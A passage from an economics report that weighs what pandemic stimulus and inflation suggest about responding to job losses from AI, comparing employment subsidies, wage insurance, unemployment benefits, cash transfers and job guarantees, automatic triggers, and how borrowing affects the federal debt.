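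American households had also received much more money. Real disposable income, which is income after taxes, including government payments and adjusted for inflation, jumped in the United States after the first and third packages but rose only moderately elsewhere. Unemployment was a poor measure of slack while governments were closing businesses, so the researchers used the gap between disposable income and its earlier trend. They averaged this gap over four quarters because households do not spend money as soon as they receive it.

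They then divided the countries into an "active" group with generous support and a "passive" group with less, and estimated how inflation in each group responded to the income gap. With the passive group's level of support, they calculated, US inflation would have been about 3 percentage points lower by the last quarter of 2021. Core inflation was then around 5 percent, so the estimate implies that the extra support caused more than half of it.

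The estimate is very uncertain, because the researchers had data for only a few quarters and ten countries. It is also at the high end of the research they cite. One study using historical US data and a different measure of slack found a much smaller effect. Some of the effect attributed to the payments may also have come from other ways the United States differed, such as its stronger demand for goods. The researchers add that without the support, the economy might have slipped into deflation, which they think would have been harder to manage.

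Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, instead modelled how wages, prices and expectations of inflation affect each other. In their model, workers ask for higher pay if they expect prices to rise, if employers are short of staff, or if past inflation has unexpectedly reduced what their wages can buy. Firms raise prices when wages or other costs rise.

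Bernanke and Blanchard fitted this model to data from before the pandemic. They measured labour market tightness by the number of vacancies for each unemployed person, and shortages by how often people searched Google for the word "shortage". They used the model to work out how much each cause had contributed to inflation.

An example shows why the causes behave differently. Suppose inflation starts at 2 percent, and everyone forecasts the coming year's inflation by giving 80 percent weight to their long-run expectation and 20 percent to last year's inflation. The long-run expectation moves 5 percent of the way towards actual inflation each year. The table compares a single 5 percent jump in prices, such as an oil shock, with a labour market so tight that it adds half a percentage point to wage growth every year. This report's calculations use round numbers and leave out workers' attempts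 to recover lost buying power.

| Year | Inflation after a one-off price jump (%) | Inflation with a persistently tight labour market (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 2.7 |

The price jump causes a large burst of inflation that mostly fades within two years. The tight labour market adds little inflation at first, but by the third year it adds more than the price jump does, and the effect lasts as long as employers are short of staff.

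Bernanke and Blanchard found a similar sequence in the United States. Most of the surge that began in 2021 came from higher food and energy prices and from shortages of particular goods, such as cars. The labour market contributed little at first but had a more lasting effect. Blanchard had warned in 2021 that the third package would overheat the economy. He was right that inflation would be high, but neither he nor the Federal Reserve had focused on the goods market, where most of the early inflation arose.

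This does not establish that supply problems, rather than government spending, caused the inflation, although it is often read that way. INET's *Bernanke and Blanchard's Obsession with the Wage-Price Spiral*, a critical review, describes the energy, food and supply-chain shocks in the model as "supply-side". But Bernanke and Blanchard write that strong demand helped to raise commodity prices. They also cite Julian di Giovanni and colleagues, and Guerrieri and colleagues, for the argument that shortages came from strong demand and a shift from services to durable goods, combined with limits on supply. If families spent their cheques on cars while factories were short of chips, car prices rose. The model counts that rise as a price shock, even though the cheques helped to cause it.

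The economist Jason Furman made this objection at the conference where the paper was presented. In *Inflation*, Furman (2023) points out that the model does not determine whether fiscal and monetary policy raised prices through shortages, food or energy. He thought that core inflation had run at about 5 percent a year, that most of it was predictable from the policies, and that the war in Ukraine explained most of the extra rise in overall inflation (Furman, 2023). The two findings are compatible because Jordà and his co-authors estimated how much the payments raised inflation by any route, while Bernanke and Blanchard showed that the route was mostly through goods and commodities, with the labour market mattering later.

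In *An Analysis of Pandemic-Era Inflation in 11 Economies* (Bernanke and Blanchard, 2024), ten central banks applied the model to their own economies. Most found the same pattern of price shocks first and labour markets later, though the size of the effects varied. The price shocks faded faster than in the 1970s, which Bernanke and Blanchard credit to people's confidence that central banks would control inflation and to the disappearance of contracts that raised wages automatically with prices. *What Caused the US Pandemic-Era Inflation?* (Bernanke and Blanchard, 2025), the published version of the original study, reaches the same conclusion. US inflation fell to 2.9 percent in 2024 while unemployment stayed around 4 percent, lower than many economists had feared.

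### Countries that spent less

Countries that gave households less money also had high inflation, but later. Economists at the Chicago Fed found that by May 2022, US inflation was near the middle of the range for the countries they compared. The Economic Policy Institute's *Rising inflation is a global problem* notes that core inflation had risen in all but one of the countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and argues that US policies cannot explain a worldwide rise.

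That shows US spending was not the only cause, but the spending may still have had an effect. Much of the later inflation came from energy. American crude oil rose from less than $70 a barrel in late summer 2021 to more than $100 for most of March to July 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, according to NBER's *Unpacking the Causes of Pandemic-Era Inflation in the US*. Europe was more exposed to rising energy prices than the United States, so core inflation, which excludes food and energy, gives a fairer comparison. It rose faster and further in the United States in 2021 and early 2022 than in France, Germany, Italy or Canada, according to the American Action Forum. The Chicago Fed economists also say the United States stood out for its strong demand for durable goods, its large fiscal stimulus and the contribution of goods other than food and energy to its inflation.

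The evidence suggests that supply problems would have caused a good deal of inflation anyway, and that American support probably added to it, perhaps by 1 to 3 percentage points at its peak. That range is a judgement, because the estimates differ so much.

### What the pandemic suggests about automation

The pandemic is the best evidence that a government can replace lost income for millions of people within weeks. As with automation, the losses began in some sectors and could spread to others when the people affected cut their spending.

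Unlike automation, the pandemic reduced supply. People could not spend their cheques at closed restaurants, so much of the money went to goods, and some stayed in savings accounts until the economy reopened and people spent it at the same time. Automation lets firms make more while shops stay open, so support of the same size should cause less inflation once firms have built the machines. Prices could still rise before then, as they do by 4.6 percent in the running example.

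In one respect, automation could repeat 2021, when total output had almost recovered but the particular things people wanted to buy were scarce. After automation, government cheques could push up rents and the price of care, just as stimulus money pushed up the price of cars. A government that watched only the unemployment rate would miss these price rises, as forecasters did in 2021.

Pandemic support also had to last only until employers recalled their staff. Government payments can cover the claims handler's bills while she looks for a new job, but the fast recovery of 2020 to 2022 is a poor guide to how long her search would take.

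The inflation may have made a similar response less likely. Reuters argues that the pandemic should have taught governments that they can manage a shortage of demand, but that the price rises turned officials and voters against large-scale spending. Parliaments acted within weeks when the virus closed whole industries at once. Job losses from AI might build up over years, one occupation at a time, with no equally obvious moment to act.

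## Which forms of support do best

Voters who remember the inflation of 2021 and 2022 may accept less spending next time, so governments will need to choose their measures carefully. A government can send cash to everyone, pay unemployment benefits, subsidise work, buy goods and services, or hire people directly. These measures differ in how much spending each dollar restores, how they affect employers' costs and prices, whether they help people into new jobs, and how quickly they start.

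The table applies them to the slump example, again holding the capital stock, money wages and the real interest rate fixed. A tax on owners pays for each policy. The figures are this report's calculations from Fornaro and Wolf's parameters, with output, employment and prices all set to 100 before automation.

| Policy | Yearly cost | Output | Private employment | Price level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
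| None | 0 | 93.0 | 87 | 98.6 |
| Unemployment benefits worth half of lost pay | 1.7 | 97.2 | 94 | 102.0 |
| Public jobs at 60 percent of the old wage | 1.9 | 97.6 | 95 | 102.3 |
| Cheques to workers, or public purchases | 3.1 | 100.6 | 100 | 104.6 |
| Equal cheques to everyone | 3.5 | 100.6 | 100 | 104.6 |
| Subsidy of 4.4 percent of wages | 2.6 | 99.4 | 98 | 99.1 |
| Subsidy of 5.1 percent of wages | 3.1 | 100.6 | 100 | 99.3 |

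In the model, each unit of public money raises output by about 2.4 units under every form of support except equal cheques to everyone, because workers spend all they receive. Equal cheques raise it slightly less because owners, a tenth of the population, save their share. In a real economy the differences are larger, and the flood survey added more to output than any of the cheques did.

Prices differ much more between forms of support. Government cheques and purchases that bring everyone back to work leave prices 4.6 percent higher than before automation, while an employer subsidy that costs the same and restores as many jobs leaves them slightly lower.

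### Employment subsidies

An employment subsidy refunds part of what an employer spends on wages. Suppose a restaurant pays a cook $1,000 a week and the government refunds $44. The cook still earns $1,000, but the restaurant's labour cost falls to $956. If its competitors get the same refund, the restaurant has to pass the saving on to customers, so the cook's $1,000 buys more.

Automation makes such a refund useful because it lowers the real labour cost at which firms will employ everyone, by about 4.4 percent in the example. Without a subsidy, that fall has to come from higher prices, since money wages do not fall. With a subsidy at rate s, the full-employment price level becomes

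P = (1 − s) × W × L / ((1 − J) × Y<sup>p</sup>)

The only change from the earlier price formula is the factor 1 − s. When s is 4.4 percent, this factor cancels the effect of automation, so the price level at full employment is the same as before. The government pays for the fall in labour cost, so workers do not have to accept lower real pay.

The subsidy also raises spending. Workers now receive (1 − J) / (1 − s) of output, or 0.57 / 0.956 = 0.596, which is almost the 0.60 they received before automation. The subsidy costs 2.6 percent of output and brings output to within about 1 percent of potential. Although the government subsidises every job in the economy, it spends about two-fifths of a year's pay for each job regained, because each rehired worker's spending helps to employ others.

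The claims handler does not get her old job back, because Fornaro and Wolf assume that the subsidy is too small to change which tasks firms automate. In the example, a machine still does an automatable task for about 13 percent less than a subsidised worker. The new jobs are in tasks that machines cannot do, so she has to move to one of those. A subsidy large enough to make her cheaper than the software would keep her in her old job, but the economy would lose the productivity gain from automation.

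The good result for prices depends on competition. If a few large firms kept the refund as profit, the money would go to owners, who would save most of it. Evidence from Sweden is mixed. Sweden cut employers' payroll tax on young workers by about half in the late 2000s, and *Payroll Taxes, Firm Behavior, and Rent Sharing* (Saez, Schoefer and Seim, 2019) compares these workers with slightly older ones. Youth employment rose by 2 to 3 percentage points, but young workers' take-home pay did not rise relative to the older group's. Firms with many young employees grew faster. Workers as a group gained mainly through having more work.

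Ghassibe and Zanetti's finding that payroll tax cuts do little in demand-driven recessions is a stronger reason for doubt. A restaurant with too few customers has little reason to hire another cook, even if cooks become cheaper to employ. The subsidy works in the slump Fornaro and Wolf describe because owners pay for it and workers have more to spend, which brings the restaurant more customers. The subsidy would lose much of that effect if the government financed it by cutting other support for workers.

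Fornaro and Wolf caution that a subsidy slows investment while the economy is at full employment and encourages it once demand is too weak. A subsidy does most to hold prices down in the first years of automation, but in those years it also slows the building of the machines that would later lower prices.

The other caveat is that the model taxes owners a lump sum, which is the same whatever they earn or invest, so the tax gives them no reason to invest less. Real governments would have to tax something owners can change, such as profits, which could discourage investment.

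A subsidy could start quickly because it has the same effect as cutting the labour taxes that employers already pay. American employers pay 7.65 percent of most wages in payroll tax, so a cut of 4.4 points would remove more than half of it. But the tax funds Social Security and Medicare, the federal pension and health programmes for older people, so the government would have to replace the revenue.

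### Wage insurance

A person who has lost a well-paid job may turn down the first offers she gets because they pay so much less. Wage insurance pays workers part of the difference for a limited time. In an example from Brookings' *Wage insurance* (2016), a worker who earned $800 a week finds a new job at $400, and the insurance pays her $200 a week, for a total of $600. Under the plan the paper describes, payments begin only when she starts work and stop two years after she lost her old job, so she loses a week of payments for each week she waits.

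The best evidence comes from Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for Americans who lost their jobs because of international trade. Under its standard terms, workers had to take part in training and received longer unemployment benefits. Workers aged 50 or over could choose wage insurance instead, which covered up to half of their lost pay for up to two years and required no training.

*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) uses that age limit as a natural experiment. People who lose their jobs at 51 and at 49 are much alike, but only the older ones could claim wage insurance. The researchers linked programme applications to census records of the later jobs and earnings of 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms. Disability benefits also become easier to qualify for at 50, which draws some people out of work. To remove that effect, the researchers subtracted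 the change at age 50 among workers whose applications the Department of Labor had rejected.

Eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years (AI Frontiers gives these figures as percentages, which makes the effect sound smaller). The effect faded to zero after four years. Over those four years, eligible workers earned about $18,000 more, not counting the insurance payments, than workers just too young to qualify, who earned $68,630 on average. Most of the gain came from returning to work sooner, as eligible workers spent about four fewer months out of work in total.

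The programme paid for itself because the government collected more tax and paid less in unemployment benefits. The evidence on cost is stronger for this programme than for any other measure in this comparison.

Wage insurance had less effect on job moves than its supporters had hoped. They expected the payments to help people leave declining industries and learn new trades on the job. Most workers in the study changed industry, but those with wage insurance were no more likely than those without it to do so or to move house. The researchers suggest that workers aged 50 may be too late in their careers for the payments to have these effects, so a scheme open to a 30-year-old claims handler might do better. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of workers in Virginia, found that wage insurance and the programme's training may have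 had similar long-run effects on employment and earnings.

Minor rules can keep people from using wage insurance. Canada tested a more generous version in five cities, paying people 75 percent of their lost wages if they found a full-time job within 26 weeks. Few collected the money, and the effects were modest. Germany required people to apply before they started the new job, and few took part there either.

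The American result also comes from a small programme, and a national one could work differently. If a restaurant knows that half its applicants will receive a top-up, it can offer lower pay, as Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024) warns. Wage insurance would then work more like an employment subsidy, with some of the public money going to employers through lower wage costs and less of it helping workers.

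Wage insurance might also only change who gets a job. Where vacancies are scarce, an insured worker who accepts one sooner takes it from somebody else. Hyman and colleagues found similar effects in areas of high and low unemployment, which is somewhat reassuring, but no area in their data had the mass job losses needed to test this. In a slump, wage insurance would need to be combined with another policy that raises demand.

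### Unemployment benefits and cash

Unemployment insurance sends money to people who have just lost their pay, and they tend to spend it quickly. It is also an automatic stabiliser, because payments rise with layoffs and fall when people return to work, without a new law.

In the running example, a benefit that replaces half of lost pay reduces job losses from 13 in every 100 workers to about 6. Raising the replacement rate to 75 percent helps only a little, leaving about 5 in every 100 out of work. The benefit cannot eliminate the remaining losses because the government pays less as people are rehired. Eliminating them requires support that continues when everyone has a job, such as a cheque or a subsidy.

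A long-standing objection to generous benefits is that they discourage people from taking jobs. Pandemic unemployment benefits were a large-scale test of this. In spring 2020, Congress added $600 a week, so that about three-quarters of eligible workers could receive more than they had earned at work. The supplement ended in July 2020, and a smaller one of $300 a week began in January 2021.

Ganong, Greig and colleagues (2024), in *Spending and Job-Finding Impacts of Expanded Unemployment Benefits*, used bank account data to track recipients. They compared unemployed people with people in work around the dates when the supplements started and stopped. They also compared workers at different pay levels, because a flat $600 is much larger relative to a dishwasher's pay than an engineer's and so should have done more to discourage low-paid workers from finding work.

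Recipients of the supplements spent roughly a quarter to two-fifths of each extra dollar within a month. Even those who had built up savings from earlier payments spent at high rates, so a lack of cash does not fully explain the spending. The supplements slowed the return to work only slightly.

That result may not carry over to permanent benefits. Recipients knew that the supplements would end soon, and many expected their old employer to recall them. Someone whose occupation has shrunk may need to search for longer and accept lower pay, and generous benefits might delay that. Phil Gramm, a former Republican senator, and Michael Solon of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, argue that programmes of this kind have done little for displaced workers and could leave millions idle. The pandemic evidence counts against the idleness claim for temporary payments, and the results for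 wage insurance fit poorly with the claim that past programmes did little good.

When unemployed people search for work more slowly, this does little harm to the economy if jobs are scarce, because someone else fills the vacancy, but it raises wages and prices if employers cannot find staff.

American unemployment insurance has large gaps. States set most of the rules, so the size and length of benefits vary widely. People who have never had a job cannot claim it, which matters because slower hiring of young people is among the clearest signs of harm from AI so far. Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance* estimates that millions of workers whom AI may affect would receive nothing under current law.

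Senate Democrats proposed to fill some of these gaps in October 2026. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), the bill would set national minimum benefits and create a jobseeker's allowance for people outside the unemployment insurance system, such as gig workers. The draft text, the U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), would require at least 26 weeks of benefits that replace 75 percent of earlier pay, up to a ceiling of at least two-thirds of the state's average wage. A handler who earned $1,200 a week would receive $900, or $867 if her state had an average weekly wage of $1,300 and set the lowest permitted ceiling.

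A universal cheque avoids these gaps because everyone gets it. It also doesn't directly penalise taking a job, since recipients keep the money when they do. But having more money can lead people to work less. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt and colleagues (2024) randomly chose 1,000 low-income Americans to receive $1,000 a month for three years and compared them with 2,000 who received $50 a month. The larger payments reduced work by one to two hours a week. This is too small to support the fear that people would stop working, though a payment expected for life might have a larger effect.

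Universal cash is quick to send, but most of it goes to people who still have jobs. In an economy with few idle workers, it raises prices in the sectors that are already short of staff. The Kenyan grants raised prices very little, but they went to villages with a lot of spare capacity. In the model of seven competing firms, basic income also leaves firms' incentive to automate unchanged.

### Public purchases and public jobs

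Purchases did better than cheques in the Canadian two-sector model because a government can choose to buy from the sector that has idle workers. But purchases take time, because officials have to write contracts and choose suppliers. The US government took about two years to pay out most of the money from the 2009 Recovery Act. If officials order the wrong things, such as new buildings in a city short of electricians, they raise costs for everybody else.

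Direct government hiring is the surest way to reach people whom employers pass over. A South Korean programme provided work for about 840,000 people over 60 in 2021, according to AI Frontiers. A job guarantee goes further by offering a public job at a set wage to anyone who wants one.

India had the largest scheme of this kind, which promised every rural household 100 days of paid work a year. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2023), in *General Equilibrium Effects of (Improving) Public Employment Programs*, studied a reform in the state of Andhra Pradesh that made sure workers were paid on time and in full. The state introduced it in a random order across 157 sub-districts with about 19 million people. Earnings of households in the programme rose by 14 percent and poverty fell by 26 percent. Only a seventh of the extra income came from the public jobs. The rest came from private work,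 because private wages and employment both rose.

Employment does not usually grow when wages rise. The researchers think that landowners could hold wages down because workers had few alternatives. Once workers could rely on public work, landowners had to pay more, and they hired more people. The effect was largest where a few families owned most of the land. In a city with many competing employers, higher wages would be more likely to raise prices or eliminate some private jobs.

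A much smaller test took place in Marienthal, an Austrian settlement where sociologists had studied the effects of mass unemployment in the 1930s after its textile mill closed. From 2020, the public employment service offered a guaranteed job to everyone there who had been out of work for a year or more. Kasy and Lehner (2023), in *Employing the Unemployed of Marienthal*, paired similar participants and randomly chose which member of each pair started first. They also compared the town with similar ones.

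Participants had higher incomes, more security and more social contact, but their health did not measurably change. Long-term unemployment in the town fell sharply, and other residents did not lose jobs as a result. Only about 60 people took part, so the project provides a lot of evidence about the value of work to them but almost none about its effect on prices.

#### Would a fixed wage steady prices?

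The economists Bill Mitchell, L. Randall Wray and Pavlina Tcherneva argue that a job guarantee would control inflation as well as unemployment. Mitchell traces the idea to an Australian scheme in which the government bought wool at a fixed price when demand was weak and sold it when demand recovered. A job guarantee would do the same with labour. In a slump, people who lost private jobs would move to public ones at a fixed wage, and their spending would keep demand from falling as far. In a boom, firms would hire them away by paying a little more, and public spending would fall automatically. Because firms could recruit from this pool of people already in work, they would not have to bid up wages to hire from one another.

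The running example gives the claim some support. In it, 13 of every 100 workers lose their jobs. When public jobs pay 60 percent of the old wage, 5 of the 13 take them, and the other 8 return to private work because the public employees spend their pay. Prices end up 2.3 percent above their starting level, about half the rise that cheques cause, because private firms do not have to hire the last few workers, who would add the least output. However, the 5 workers in public jobs earn much less than they used to.

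Critics dispute the calculation's assumption that public jobs do not affect private wages. The British economist Malcolm Sawyer (2003), in *Employer of Last Resort*, doubted that such a scheme could deliver both full employment and stable prices. People in guaranteed jobs might be badly underemployed, and inflation could still arise when firms ran out of capacity. Workers with a decent job to fall back on can also demand more from private employers, as they did in India. The Australian wool scheme is also a warning, because it collapsed in 1991 after the authorities set the price too high and filled warehouses with wool they could not sell.

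The wage is therefore the main difficulty. *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (Main Street Independent, 2026) reports that Ayanna Pressley, a Democratic member of the House, reintroduced a resolution in October 2026 for a federal job guarantee with locally run jobs at $25 an hour or more. The median American worker earned $23.80 an hour in 2024, so a $25 guarantee would offer a raise to a large part of the workforce, and private employers would have to match it or lose staff. Prices would rise once, probably by a lot, and the wage would steady them only afterwards. The $15 wage Tcherneva proposed in 2020 would affect fewer employers but replace less of a claims handler's pay.

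A job guarantee also restrains wages only in jobs its workers can do. A pool of former claims handlers does not stop hospitals from raising pay to compete for nurses. If automation kept reducing private demand for labour, the pool would grow every year instead of growing in slumps and shrinking in booms. It would become a permanent part of the economy, and the public would expect its work to be worth the cost.

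Narrower schemes avoid some of these problems. *Van Hollen Bill Would Create Federally Backed Jobs For Long-Term Unemployed Workers* (Brown, 2026) describes a Senate bill to create temporary paid jobs for the 2 million long-term unemployed Americans. If all of them worked full time at $25 an hour, their wages would total $104 billion a year, about a third of a percent of output. Because private employers are already reluctant to hire this group, the public jobs would draw few workers away from private ones.

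Edwards (2026), an American labour economist, suggests letting workers choose a public job instead of unemployment benefits, starting with existing programmes such as AmeriCorps, the national service scheme. She sees health insurance as the biggest obstacle to long-term support for the unemployed, since many Americans get it through an employer and face very high costs when they lose their job.

### Would automatic triggers fire?

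Even a well-designed measure can fail if it arrives late. Automatic triggers reduce delays by starting or extending support when a statistic crosses a set level, so Congress does not have to agree in the middle of a crisis.

The best-known trigger comes from Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist. In 2019 she proposed that the government send people cheques totalling 0.7 percent of GDP once the three-month average unemployment rate had risen at least half a percentage point above its low from the previous twelve months. Unemployment had risen by that much early in every American recession since 1970.

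The Senate Democrats' new proposal builds on a 2025 unemployment bill that uses the same test. According to the *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025) from Senator Bennet's office, the bill would add 13 weeks of benefits when the test is met or when unemployment reaches 5.5 percent, nationally or in a single state. The extension would grow to 26 weeks at 6.5 percent, 39 at 7.5 percent and 52 at 8.5 percent.

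These rules would work well in a sudden slump. If automation speeds up in recessions, as AI Frontiers expects, they would trigger support early and probably at the right time. A slow shock would be different. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) sets out four scenarios for the next 30 years. In the most severe, AI permanently displaces many workers, unemployment rises by 2 percentage points and the share of adults in the labour force falls by 4 points.

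If that rise in unemployment were steady, it would be about 0.07 points a year, roughly a seventh of the pace that Sahm's test requires. Starting from 4.0 percent in November 2026, the national rate would take more than 20 years to reach 5.5 percent, and it would never include people who had given up looking for work. Dynan and colleagues point out that gradual change causes fewer layoffs, because some workers retire and new ones choose other fields. In that case, a trigger that failed to activate would do less harm, but workers who could neither retire nor choose another field would still go without support.

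A fast shock in a few occupations could also go unnoticed. If AI hit occupations that employ 5 percent of the workforce, unemployment in them would have to jump by 10 points within a year, say from 4 to 14 percent, to raise the national rate by half a point. State triggers would help if the jobs were concentrated in one place, as insurance jobs often are.

A trigger can also start payments when there is no recession. In July 2024 the American unemployment rate passed Sahm's threshold, but no recession followed. Part of the rise came from more people entering the labour force, and Sahm said the signal might be exaggerated. The payments she proposed would have totalled about $200 billion while inflation was still above the Federal Reserve's target. In late 2026 the unemployment rate was lower than a year earlier, although fewer people had jobs. A trigger based on the share of people aged 25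 to 54 who have a job would be less likely to give a false signal, because it takes account of people who stop looking for work.

A government cannot tell from national statistics where to send the money. In the Canadian two-sector model, automation raises economy-wide unemployment by 1.2 points if nothing else changes. If that happened within a year, it would set off Sahm's trigger for automatic payments, but people would spend most of that money in the sector that had no unemployed workers left to hire.

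Support can instead depend on how a person lost their job. The Senate Democrats' bill would create "Transition Wages" for people who lose their jobs to technological change. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reports that they could receive up to 26 more weeks of support while they retrain, whatever the national unemployment rate. However, someone would have to decide whether technology caused each job loss.

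Trade Adjustment Assistance had trouble identifying which workers had lost their jobs because of imports. Hyman and colleagues found that workers whose applications the Department of Labor approved looked much like those it refused. Job losses caused by AI would be even harder to identify, because an employer can adopt software, lose customers and reorganise in the same year.

*Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* concludes that governments should avoid special schemes altogether. The article, published in The Argument, imagines a programme for radiologists, whom many people once expected AI to replace, that would have paid people who did not need help. It recommends improving general stabilisers such as unemployment insurance, which help whoever turns out to need it. This is sound advice on eligibility, but general benefits still need a trigger that detects slow or local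 losses. Wage insurance open to everyone would avoid both difficulties, since it pays when someone's new job pays less than the old one, whatever the cause. Litan, one of the economists behind the earlier wage-insurance plan, has published a costed version for AI, *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*.

None of these measures was close to becoming law in late 2026. Blake thought the Democrats' bill was unlikely to get through a Republican-controlled committee. The Trump administration had instead proposed a rule requiring people to search for more jobs each week to keep their benefits, according to CBS News' *Trump administration proposes stricter work search rules to qualify for unemployment benefits*. Such a rule might shorten unemployment where employers are short of staff, but where software has reduced vacancies, it would mostly produce more applications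 for the same jobs.

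## Paying for support when the job losses last

In the comparisons of cheques, subsidies and public jobs, a tax on owners paid for each one. Governments in a slump usually borrow instead, which is the right choice if the slump is short. Suppose the claims handler is out of work for a year and the government borrows $30,000 to support her. When she finds a job, the payments stop and she starts paying tax on her wages again. The government need not hurry to repay the $30,000, because the debt shrinks relative to the economy as the economy grows. Raising taxes during the slump could have lost the restaurant some of its remaining customers.

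Even a large programme is affordable if it is temporary. In the running example, two years of transfers at 3.1 percent of output leave a debt of about 6 percent of output. If the interest rate were one percentage point above the economy's growth rate, the government would have to pay about 0.06 percent of output a year to stop that debt growing faster than the economy.

If the handler's wage never comes back, this government and later ones have to pay support every year. Where the money comes from then affects prices much more.

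### Borrowing, taxing and creating money

In the first year, it hardly matters whether the government taxes owners or borrows from them, as long as they would have saved the money. Either way, the 3.1 units of support raise output from 93.0 to 100.6 and prices by 4.6 percent.

If the government taxes owners to fund the cheques, they pay 3.1 units each year, mostly out of savings, and accumulate no new claims on the government. Taxing workers instead would take back the money they received in cheques, and the slump would continue.

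If the government borrows from owners, they hand over the same 3.1 units each year but receive bonds, which make them wealthier. In Fornaro and Wolf's version of the model with a separate bond market, bonds pay 0.5 percent a year after inflation, so the debt reaches about 100 units, or a full year's output, after 30 years. Owners in the model spend about 1 percent of any extra wealth each year. By then they spend 1 unit more, which becomes 2.4 units of extra demand after applying the multiplier of 2.4. If the government still paid the full 3.1 units, total spending would exceed what the economy could produce. Prices would rise, or the central bank would raise interest rates, which would increase the government's interest bill. The government could avoid this by cutting the cheques by about a third as owners spent more. It would not need to cut them if owners expected higher taxes later and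 saved their bonds to pay them.

The government could also pay with new money, as in Elon Musk's proposal. The central bank credits the government's account, the government sends the handler a cheque, and her bank gains an equal amount of reserves, the deposits that banks hold at the central bank. She spends the money as she would if the government had borrowed it. The Federal Reserve pays banks interest on reserves, so the public sector still owes interest on what it has spent, at a rate that can change overnight.

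If the central bank stopped paying that interest, banks would try to lend out the reserves and interest rates would fall towards zero. In an economy with no slack, people would borrow and spend more until prices had risen enough for them to want to hold the extra money. Only banknotes are a free source of funds, because people choose to hold them even though they pay no interest. Roughly $2.4 trillion of dollar notes are in circulation. If that amount grows by 4 percent a year, it provides about $100 billion a year, a tenth of the transfer the example would require in the United States.

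| How the government funds 3.1 units a year | Output at first | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on owners | 100.6 | No debt |
| Borrowing from owners | 100.6 | Debt of about 100, and too much demand unless the cheques shrink |
| New money, with interest on reserves | 100.6 | Much the same as borrowing |
| New money, without interest on reserves | 100.6 or more | Inflation once the slack has gone |
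| Tax on workers | 93.0 | No debt, and the slump continues |

When interest rates are at their lower bound near zero, reserves and short-term government bonds both pay almost nothing, so creating money is no more inflationary than borrowing, and no cheaper. The two differ in a recovery, when the central bank needs to raise rates. A government that relied on creating interest-free money every year would have a strong motive to stop the bank from raising them.

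### Interest rates, growth and the debt

Economists measure a government's debt against GDP. Interest makes the debt grow, while economic growth makes GDP grow. The debt ratio therefore stays constant if the government's primary deficit, which is its deficit before interest payments, equals

d = b × (g − r) / (1 + g)

Here d is the primary deficit and b is the debt, both as shares of GDP, g is the growth rate of GDP in dollars, and r is the average interest rate on the debt. If growth is above the interest rate, the government can run a modest primary deficit forever. If growth is below the interest rate, the government needs a primary surplus just to keep debt steady as a share of GDP.

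Suppose a country has debt of 100 percent of GDP and an otherwise balanced primary budget. It starts paying its displaced workers 3.1 percent of GDP a year and borrows all of it. The table is based on GDP growth of 4 percent a year.

| Interest rate | Debt after 30 years (% of GDP) | Where the debt settles (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 156 | 322, after several centuries |
| 4% | 193 | Never |
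| 5% | 240 | Never |

Delaying the tax rise also makes it larger. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a government that raised taxes at the start would have to collect 4.1 percent of GDP to pay for the support and hold its debt at 100 percent of GDP. A government that borrowed for 30 years first would have to collect 5.4 percent to hold its debt at 240 percent.

The United States already runs a deficit. *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026), from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares forecasts for Congress, projects a primary deficit of 2.6 percent of GDP in 2026 and a total deficit of 5.8 percent. The debt is about 101 percent of GDP. Its average interest rate is 3.4 percent, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation, which campaigns for lower deficits. The CBO's figures imply that GDP will grow by about 3.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036. By the formula, the government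 could run a primary deficit of about 0.4 percent of GDP without raising the debt ratio. The actual primary deficit is more than six times that.

Auerbach and Gale (2026), in *An Update on the Federal Budget Outlook*, show that even this small allowance will soon disappear. The CBO expects the average interest rate to pass the growth rate in 2031 and to exceed it by 0.63 percentage points in 2056, when the debt reaches 175 percent of GDP. To bring the debt back to 99 percent of GDP by 2056, Congress would have to cut spending or raise taxes by 2.33 percent of GDP from 2027, about $707 billion a year in today's economy. If Congress extends temporary tax cuts and maintains government services, as it usually does, the debt reaches 211 percent of GDP in 2056 rather than 175 percent.

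Small changes in interest rates have a large effect on the debt over 30 years. Auerbach and Gale calculate that it would reach only 152 percent of GDP if the average rate stayed at its 2027 level. Ma (2026), in *Here's how much worse U.S. debt could get as Treasury yields surge*, reports that it would reach 222 percent if rates were one percentage point higher than the CBO expects. In September 2026, yields on US government bonds were at their highest in two decades.

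Growth could steady the ratio of debt to GDP, but it would have to be very fast. With a primary deficit of 2.6 percent of GDP and an interest rate of 3.4 percent, GDP would have to grow by about 6.2 percent a year in nominal terms, or about 4 percent after inflation. Faster growth also tends to raise interest rates, which increases the growth needed. The head of the CBO put the required rate at 5 to 6 percent and called it "probably not plausible", while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued that 3 percent would be enough (Ma 2026, *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*).

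### How much AI could improve the budget

Dynan and colleagues estimate how AI would affect the federal debt if Congress changed nothing. They start from the CBO projection, in which the debt rises from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056. In their scenario, AI speeds up the growth of total factor productivity, the output that firms get from a given amount of labour and capital.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth (points a year) | Workers who lose jobs | Who receives the extra income | Debt in 2056 (% of GDP) |
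|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO projection | – | – | – | 175 |
| Everyone gains | 0.5 | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | 136 |
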